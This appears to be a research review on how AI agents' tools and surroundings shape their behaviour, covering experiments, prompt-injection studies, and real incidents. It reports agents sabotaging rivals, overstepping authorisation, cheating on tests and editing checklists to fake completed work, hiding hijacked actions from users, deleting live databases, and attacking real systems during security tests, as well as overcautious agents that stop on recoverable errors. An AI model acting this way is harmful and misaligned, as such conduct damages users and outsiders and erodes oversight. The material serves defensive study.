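No agent crossed in any of the roughly 620 episodes where the action was unlisted. GLM-5 returned empty text for about a third of its calls in two of those conditions, so some of its zeros reflect missing answers, but the other two models never crossed either. When the action was listed and the agents were competing, stating the payoff produced a clear increase in crossings in all three models. Competition without a stated payoff had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5.

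Because the agents could cross in every condition, these differences can't come from new capabilities. This is good evidence that presenting an action changes what a model does, at least for these three models. The reason is less clear. An agent may not have considered acting on the other release until the list mentioned it, in which case the list changed its believed affordances. Listing an option may also imply that it is acceptable. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The difference matters because, if the list only supplies information, an agent that discovers the same option itself may take it just as readily.

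The agents' written reasoning suggests they crossed to gain an advantage. In 88% of crossings in the release experiment, the agent cited the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent. But Kanchi designed the situation so that crossing would be advantageous, and placed one agent behind from the start. That agent never finished its own release in any episode. Simulations showed it could have finished without crossing, but the results don't show agents giving up a legitimate plan that was working.

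Researchers often use artificial pressure of this kind because misbehaviour is otherwise hard to find. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests, and had to change the tests to produce some. They warn that if researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove one feature, misbehaviour will probably fall even if that feature had nothing to do with it, because the original high rate was partly luck. A jump from 0 to 52 episodes out of 52 is probably too large to be luck, but the rates still come from a scenario designed to tempt the agents.

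Listing an action is one of many features of a model's surroundings that affect its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 such features across 11 simulated environments and 23 models. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and what people wanted, telling it to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act.

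### Enforcing the assignment

Kanchi then used a second simulation to test whether software could prevent crossings. Two agents each had to resolve a security incident, and both needed a shared slot that went to the more severe incident. Both could finish on time if they followed the rules. An agent could delay the other by lowering the severity of the other's incident, which was a crossing, or by exaggerating the severity of its own, which was within its assignment.

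One defence was a fixed rule that blocked any action on something not assigned to the agent. The other was a smaller model that judged each action before it ran. Both stopped every crossing. The table shows how many of 40 episodes contained a crossing without a defence, and how many contained a missed deadline with and without each defence.

| Model | Crossings, no defence | Missed deadlines, no defence | Missed deadlines, fixed rule | Missed deadlines, model as judge |
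|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rule was certain to stop crossings because it refused exactly the actions the experiment counted as crossings. The fall in missed deadlines is more informative. Once the agents couldn't cross, they seldom found another way to make each other late. Both agents finished in every episode with the fixed rule.

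The exception came when Sonnet 4.5 exaggerated its own incident and took the slot, and the other agent missed its deadline. Neither defence could catch this, because the agent was allowed to change its own incident and the harm came from the false information it entered. The defended runs contained only five such exaggerations, but the software could not prevent them however strictly it enforced the assignment.

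In a small demonstration, the judge also made the opposite mistake, blocking an action that would have helped the other agent. It based its decision on whose incident the action named rather than on what the action would do.

### Labelling powerful tools

If telling agents what an action will gain makes them more likely to take it, telling them how much power a tool has might make them more careful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this with eight models and 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark, ToolPrivBench. Each scenario offers six tools that can do the job, three of which have more power than the job needs. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal HR system or by writing directly to the database, which skips the usual checks. The first call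 to each less powerful tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

The researchers added a label to every tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tried an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would do and to retry at the same level after a failure. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose safe completions rose furthest, were:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
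|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved premature use of powerful tools but barely changed how often the agent eventually used one. In a typical case without labels, the agent tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching to a powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

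The content of the labels mattered, not just the extra text. When Parkinson and colleagues used labels giving each tool's response time, premature use didn't fall significantly in any model, and it rose in two. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, labels kept most of their effect even when 30% of the values in them were random. This helps when labels are slightly wrong, but it also means that a false label from an untrustworthy tool provider could steer an agent towards a dangerous tool.

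Two small Qwen models rarely used a powerful tool just because it was available. When every tool worked the first time, they used a powerful one in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. When the ordinary tools failed at first, they turned to a powerful one prematurely in 56.6% and 63.4%. These failures did more than availability to push the models towards powerful tools, much as a losing position and a competitive reward pushed Kanchi's agents.

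Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, used a powerful tool prematurely in only 1.5% of scenarios even without labels, so labels could barely lower that rate. But it completed just 20% of the tasks, because it usually stopped and reported the errors when a simple retry would have worked.

### How often agents go beyond what someone asked

In these experiments, agents had permission to do things nobody had asked them to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested agents in the same situation across a wider range of work. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and used them to build 286 simulated tasks in areas including travel, healthcare and law. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's confidential code on the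 forum from the user's account.

In every task, the software allowed the unauthorised action, but the agent could finish without it. The researchers ran four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing a task is no evidence that the agent stayed within its instructions.

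Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. That claim is too strong, because every task they tested contains something that might lead an agent to overstep, and most ordinary work doesn't. However, they counted only the unauthorised actions specified in advance for each task, so agents may also have overstepped in ways they didn't count.

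The comparisons within the benchmark are more useful than the overall rate:

- Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut, and in 17.6% of matched runs containing prompt injection, which is text planted to make the agent follow someone else's instructions.
- Whether overstepping would cause direct harm made no significant difference overall (17.9% with harm, 20.8% without).
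- More reasoning effort didn't help on average (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort).
- GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses but 18.9% in the third.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may not have caused the difference, since more careful runs may include both more questions and less overstepping. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal, while real people may be unavailable, give inconsistent instructions or tire of being asked.

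An agent that asked for approval at every step would score well on authorisation but be of little use. *DelegationBench* (2026) notes that the benchmark measures only overreach, and cites another test in which models judging proposed actions were much more likely to hold up authorised work than to let unsafe work through.

### Tools that make behaviour safer

Adding an action can also reduce misbehaviour if it gives the agent an acceptable alternative. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents nine problems whose faulty automatic tests could reject a correct solution. Agents in this position sometimes cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. Some agents also received a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, a written policy against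 cheating, or both. Eight models attempted each problem five times in each condition.

| What the agent received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models never cheated, and the two that still did were Gemini models. Agents that filed a report almost never cheated in the same run. The share of problems solved hardly changed (50.6% with neither, 52.5% with both), so the agents don't appear to have used reports as an excuse to give up.

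The reporting tool was weaker by itself. A brief instruction against cheating, with no new tool, reduced the rate to 16.9%, close to the 15.0% for the tool alone. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with only the tool than with neither measure. The tool may also work partly because agents learn from it that faulty tests are possible and that someone wants to hear about them, just as agents learned from Kanchi's list that they could act on a rival's release. Gomez included only models that cheated in at least 8% of their initial runs, so the results don't cover the six models that cheated less often.

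Still, the experiment shows that giving an agent more actions does not always make it misbehave more. The effect depends on what the new action is for and whether the agent already has a legitimate way to deal with its problem.

### Do newer models behave differently?

Offering an action changes how some models behave in some situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed the line in 9 of 10 episodes of Kanchi's most tempting security scenario. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did in 100 of Kanchi's episodes. In one of them, Sonnet 5.5 called sabotaging the other agent's incident "a tempting shortcut" but declined because harming the other participant would be wrong.

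The 100 episodes cover two models and several conditions, and in some of those conditions older models almost never crossed either. Each new model faced the most tempting security scenario only ten times, and a model that crosses in a quarter of such episodes could still go ten in a row without crossing. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. GPT-6 Astra had no crossings in its 30 security episodes, but it returned no text for more than 90% of its calls, so its reasons can't be examined.

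The two Claude models mostly explained their refusals in terms of harm and fairness, and only about 28% of the explanations mentioned whose job it was. This may be why the improvement doesn't carry over to Zhang and colleagues' tasks, where the average rates for four 2026 models ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. Sabotaging a rival is obviously hostile, while archiving a few extra emails can look like good service. A model can reliably refuse sabotage and still treat whatever it has permission to do as part of its job.

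Järviniemi and colleagues found that, across 23 models, more capable ones reacted more strongly to conflicts between their goals and people's. This was the most consistent trend in their results, though individual models varied a lot. The studies that most directly compared chat with tool use tested open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish whether having a tool, by itself, makes current leading models more willing to break a rule. Finding out would take a test that uses the same wording for chat and tool use and gives the models an equal chance to break the rule in each.

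## What can tools do in combination, and how do outside systems act back?

An auditor who checks an agent's tools one at a time can miss dangers that arise only when the agent has several of them. For example, an agent that can read a company's files, read strangers' messages and send email may leak the files to a stranger whose message influences it. Reading the files would be fairly safe if no outsider could influence the agent, as would reading the messages if the agent had no secrets to give away. The risk can also change while the agent works, because outside systems respond to its actions and their responses enter its next prompt.

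### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Suppose the consultant gives her assistant one tool for each. It can read her contracts, read messages strangers send through her website's contact form, and send email.

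| Tools | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| Contracts | Nothing, because no outsider's text reaches the agent |
| Contact form | Mislead the agent about what a message says |
| Email | Nothing, though the agent could still send a mistaken email |
| Contracts and contact form | Distort what the agent tells the consultant about her contracts, but not receive them |
| Contracts and email | Nothing, though the agent could send a contract to the wrong person by mistake |
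| Contact form and email | Get the agent to send spam in the consultant's name |
| All three | Leave a message telling the agent to email the contracts to a given address, and receive them |

Theft needs all three tools, just as opening the customer database in the earlier example took both a password and a network connection. Someone reviewing each tool separately would find little wrong. Reviewing combinations is much more work, since an agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

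Many real tools have more than one of the properties, which makes them harder to separate than the tools in the table. Willison points out that an email account holds private messages and receives text from anyone who knows the address. If the agent can also send mail, it has all three. Any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, for example by loading an image from an address that contains the stolen text. Willison also describes a flaw in GitHub's official MCP server, which could read issues filed by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

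Even the consultant's original assistant may have all three capabilities. It can use `list_events` to read her private appointments and the descriptions strangers wrote in their invitations, and `update_event` to send text to guests in update notices.

Companies usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route by which data got out. That doesn't help a user who connects one company's file reader to another company's messaging tool, because neither company controls the combination. Willison advises these users to avoid combining the three properties.

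### How outsiders gain the use of an agent's tools

The attack in the last row of the table is a prompt injection. The attacker has no password for the consultant's files, but the agent does. If the attacker can put instructions where the agent will read them, and the model follows them, the attacker can use the password without seeing it. The file service receives a valid credential and no sign that anything is wrong.

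Prompt injection works because the harness joins the user's request and the results of tool calls into one text. Willison, who named the attack after SQL injection, argues that models can't reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. In SQL injection, a database runs part of a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two.

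Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where the attacker is the user. A jailbroken chatbot may embarrass the company that runs it, but an agent hijacked through prompt injection can harm its own user. The severity of that harm depends on the agent's tools, because the attacker can only do what the agent can do.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a rule for developers. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

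- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. A session here means work that starts with a fresh context, so no earlier text can influence the model. The rule also follows a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser, which says code may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

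Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each pair:

| Pair | Agent | How the developer removes the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and has a user's personal details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't open web addresses it has constructed itself |
| A and C | A research assistant that fills in forms on any website | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets little private data |
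| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's live systems | A filter keeps out material by untrusted authors |

Property C is broader than Willison's third property because it includes changing state, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Willison welcomed the broader scope in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because a hijacked agent can do more than steal data.

But he objected to Meta's diagram labelling every pair "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers all sensitive systems, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

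The reply makes the rule consistent, but the developer still has to decide which systems are sensitive, which means working out what an attacker could do with each one. The rule also addresses only harm to the user. The research assistant in the table could flood a stranger's website with form submissions, and Meta accepts that the rule doesn't cover spam.

The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. The coding agent with B and C could delete a live database with no attacker involved. The travel assistant depends on a person reading each confirmation before accepting it, and Meta warns that a design that follows the rule can still fail if people approve requests without checking them. That is a serious weakness, given that Claude Code users approved nearly all the requests they saw.

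The rule applies to one session at a time, which leaves another gap if the agent keeps notes between sessions. An agent could read a malicious page in a session with A and C, save part of it to memory, and load it the next day in a session with B and C. The developer would have to treat the saved notes as untrustworthy input for the rule to hold.

### A competition to hijack agents

The largest recent public test of prompt injection across different kinds of agent was a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and CAISI helped with the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

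Participants worked on 41 simulated scenarios: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 with coding and 8 with control of a screen. Each scenario began with a conversation in which a user had given the agent a harmless task. The participant controlled one item the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

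An attack usually had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final answer concealed this from the user. Nine scenarios used only one test.

Every model could be hijacked, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13. More capable models tended to be harder to hijack, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar scores on a science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

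These rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because an attempt counted as a success only if the agent also hid the action. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Opus had a success rate of 0.5% and hid 24% of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A user who reads only an agent's final answer would miss the hidden cases.

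In other ways, the competition made attacks easier than usual. Participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though a real attacker may get several turns. They also switched off extended reasoning for most models. In a later test, 30% of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded with reasoning on, compared with 35% with it off.

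A determined attacker's overall chance of success is higher than the success rate per attempt, because they can try many times and reuse an attack that works. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Even if each attempt were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

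After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded on Opus. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks combined a claim that the agent was in a simulation with a fake control panel, which made the injected text look like privileged instructions.

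### Newer results

Attacks succeed less often against some newer models. Anthropic found that no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the same kind of test.

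*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, a 2026 benchmark paper on agents that use a browser, similarly reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Techniques recreated from earlier studies, which had reported high success rates mostly on older models, also failed in all 40 attempts.

A zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because real attackers change their approach when one fails. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that Willison summarises, tested 12 published defences. Five had stopped every fixed attack, but automated attacks that adapted to those five succeeded 71% to 99% of the time. Human attackers defeated all 12. The 15-attempt figures from Gray Swan's benchmark are more informative in this respect because they allow for repeated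 tries.

Other models remain easy to hijack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across its models, several of which were a year or more old. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a rate of only 8.4%, but its task score fell from 75.0 to 52.6 under attack, so an attacker who can't take over an agent may still be able to stop it from doing its job.

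### Feedback loops

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but an agent's surroundings can cause it to go wrong without one. When the agent acts, the outside world changes, and a description of the change enters its next prompt. The model itself stays the same, but after many rounds, much of the text it works from may result from its own actions.

Such a loop can cause harm in two ways. In output refinement, the agent keeps rewriting the same kind of output to improve a score. For example, if the consultant asks her assistant to get more replies to an invitation, it might send a reminder, learn that replies went up, and make the next one more urgent. The reply rate improves, but the assistant doesn't measure how annoyed the clients are. In policy refinement, the agent changes its whole approach. If the calendar service rejects a booking because the room is taken, the assistant might cancel someone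 else's meeting to free it. The agents that turned to more powerful tools after ordinary ones failed were reacting to feedback similarly.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested output refinement on 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay and gave feedback, and another copy rewrote it. Human readers, mostly with humanities degrees, scored the same essays using the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts.

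With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. A separate copy of the judge that had not seen the history gave scores close to the humans', so the loop seems to have caused the gap. The gap was statistically significant only when author and judge saw the same amount of history. The researchers suggest that two copies with the same context make the same mistakes about what counts as good writing. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its human scores were still rising at the end.

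The loop here damaged what it was meant to improve, but a loop can also improve its target while damaging something else. Pan, He and colleagues describe another 2024 study, by a different Pan and colleagues, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets also became more toxic.

There is stronger quantitative evidence for changes of approach. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a task with a checklist of research jobs. A model could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist so that it appeared to have done work it hadn't. After each failure, the researchers showed the model its reward and told it to reflect and try again. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. For the other three models, the rate rose from just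 above zero to as much as 97%.

More capable models found the trick more often and in fewer rounds, whereas GPT-4 had been less affected than GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment. These results needn't conflict, since a more capable model may be better at both judging essays and finding loopholes. McKee-Reid and colleagues gave the models no honest way to get a high reward, so the 97% shows what repeated feedback can lead a model to do, not how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Even so, a test that gives each model one attempt would have missed almost all of the cheating.

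Later studies found related behaviour in newer models. *COBALT* (2026) gave models coding problems with some incorrect tests. The models couldn't change the tests, but they changed their code to satisfy them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play series of text games in which they could cheat, and kept the earlier games in their context. Two never cheated. The other three, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often took several games to discover how, and once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. An agent that keeps a long record of its work may therefore repeat a bad shortcut that an agent with a fresh context would have to rediscover.

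All these loops ran in experiments, where a score took the place of customers or markets. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the effects are harder to predict in society, where even simple decision systems can change the data they later learn from. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

### Many agents on the same systems

When several agents use the same outside system, each one's actions change the environment the others act in. This can go wrong even with very simple software. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking over a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Neither program contained a language model or was faulty by itself, but each full round of updates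 raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, the price of a $100 book passes $1 million after 39 rounds.

Correlated errors are a second problem. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of misreading a notice from a bank. If their errors are independent, about ten will misread it, and a hundred doing so is practically impossible. If all 1,000 run on the same model and receive the same text, they may all get it right or all get it wrong. The average is still ten errors, but there could be a 1% chance that all 1,000 agents misread the notice.

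In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attacks that beat the most robust model also often worked on models from other companies. So a company that uses one developer's model to check another's can't assume that the two will fail independently. Dziemian and colleagues also cite research on prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to the next, like a computer worm.

Agents can cause congestion even when each one is working properly. Suppose a booking service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and agents send 1,200. If the 200 that fail are retried in the next minute, along with 1,200 new ones, the service receives 1,400 requests and 400 fail, so it receives 1,600 the minute after that. Ordinary software also causes overloads like this, and programmers reduce them by making each program wait for a random and increasing time before it retries. An agent that responds to an error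 message by trying harder could undo that precaution. The evidence on conflict between language-model agents over a scarce resource comes from experiments, such as Kanchi's simulation with two agents and one shared slot.

Bank runs caused by AI agents are more speculative still. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in a 1983 model why a run can bring down a sound bank. The bank has lent out most of its deposits, so if savers expect others to withdraw, each does better by withdrawing first. People have caused many real runs, but the AI case is an extension of the model and has not been documented. It assumes that many savers have let agents move their money, and that those agents react to the same news in the same way. The agents could then empty a bank in minutes, although each was doing what its user had asked by trying to keep the savings safe.

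## What has happened when agents acted on real systems?

Agents have deleted companies' data, broken into strangers' computers and tried to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code. News reports of such cases tend to focus on what the agent did. Asking the same five questions about each case makes them easier to compare: what access the agent had, what people had told it or what it assumed, what it did, what changed in outside systems, and whether anyone could undo the change.

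Some of these agents damaged their own users' data during ordinary work, using credentials that worked. Others attacked outsiders while taking security tests, often treating those outsiders as part of the test.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Reports differ on how it got access. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted the next day.

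The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and according to Crane, nobody at the company knew that it could also delete live data.

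Afterwards, Crane asked the agent to explain. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands in Git (a system for tracking changes to code) unless the user asked for them, and said it had broken that rule. Crane treats this text as a confession, but a model's explanation of an earlier action can be plausible without matching what caused it. The rule covers Git commands rather than databases, so the agent violated the rule's purpose more than its wording.

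The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Railway didn't require confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

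Railway restored the data, as Crane announced in a 27 April post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. But customers could not have relied on recovery. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that a deletion made this way was immediate and permanent.

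Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. In Railway's version of events, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project, but concedes that the set-up process made it easy to create one with access to the whole account. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes the case as a decision to give an agent access to the live system, though in Crane's version nobody made that decision.

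Crane and Abdelwahab do agree that the token allowed far more access than its purpose required, and that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. As in the earlier example of a password in a setup file, a list of the agent's tools might not have shown that it could reach the live database. Railway has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were.

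### Two later reports of deleted work

In July 2025, before the similar incident at PocketOS, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also appeared to mislead the user, Jason Lemkin, about whether he could recover the data. An agent's own assessment may therefore be a poor guide to whether the damage can be undone.

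A year later, a developer reported that an agent had wiped the live database of his personal website. He had connected Claude Opus 5 to the database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. One command needed a scratch database that it could wipe and rebuild, and the agent mistakenly gave it the address of the live one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, says he lost all 22 tables, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

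Unlike the PocketOS agent, this one had direct access to the live database with the developer's approval. It also stopped and reported the damage without being asked. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The evidence for this case is thin. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* lists three reports, but one is the developer's Reddit post and the other two appear to retell it. One of those two dates the accident to early August, although Antipov had already covered it on 30 July. The story is plausible and technically specific, but no company has confirmed it. *Critical Bug Report*, another user's post on Google's developer forum, describes a similar loss with a Gemini model. That post is also unconfirmed, but it gives some reason to doubt that the problem is limited to one company's models.

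A more widely reported case probably didn't involve an agent. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), the claim came from unnamed sources, who said the production company had given the agent access to its server. The same day, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (Euronews, 2026) described the agent's role as disputed.

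The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the edit and that no AI was involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that a backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could re-edit the series, but its launch moved from November to 2027. TV4's investigation wasn't independent, but it is better evidence than an anonymous claim. Without it, people might have listed the case as an AI incident based on the first headline.

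### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching its own security tests for similar behaviour. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July.

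Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gone online. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. It attacked the same organisation in four of the six runs, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The prompt described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the filters that its public products use to block hacking, though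 the models still had their safety training.

The models therefore had an important affordance that their instructions said they lacked. A model that trusted the prompt had some reason to treat everything it could reach as fictional. Test designers also often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that the exercise had gone wrong. But as the runs continued, the models found stronger evidence, and they responded to it differently:

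| Model | Runs | Effects on real systems | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
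| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that the target was real and stopped |

Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real company. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

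Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. When strangers' computers began installing the software, it treated them as scripted parts of the test.

The research model also assumed for most of its run that its targets were simulated. It stopped when it found that a machine it had broken into belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise.

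The public registry where Mythos 5 had published its software removed it after about an hour, but the 15 systems had already run it. The affected organisations could replace stolen passwords but could not undo the exposure of their data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how reliably they act as people intend). It argued that the models had done what they were asked while holding a false belief about their surroundings. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped, but warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

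Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew much of that explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It instead attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

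The main support for this view came from resampling. Researchers restarted a model partway through the recorded run, changed the evidence it had received, and checked whether it acted differently. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, although they should have stopped it if a false belief explained Mythos 5's attack. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

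The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to recognise them as coming from real systems. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being far into the task seems to have biased its judgement.

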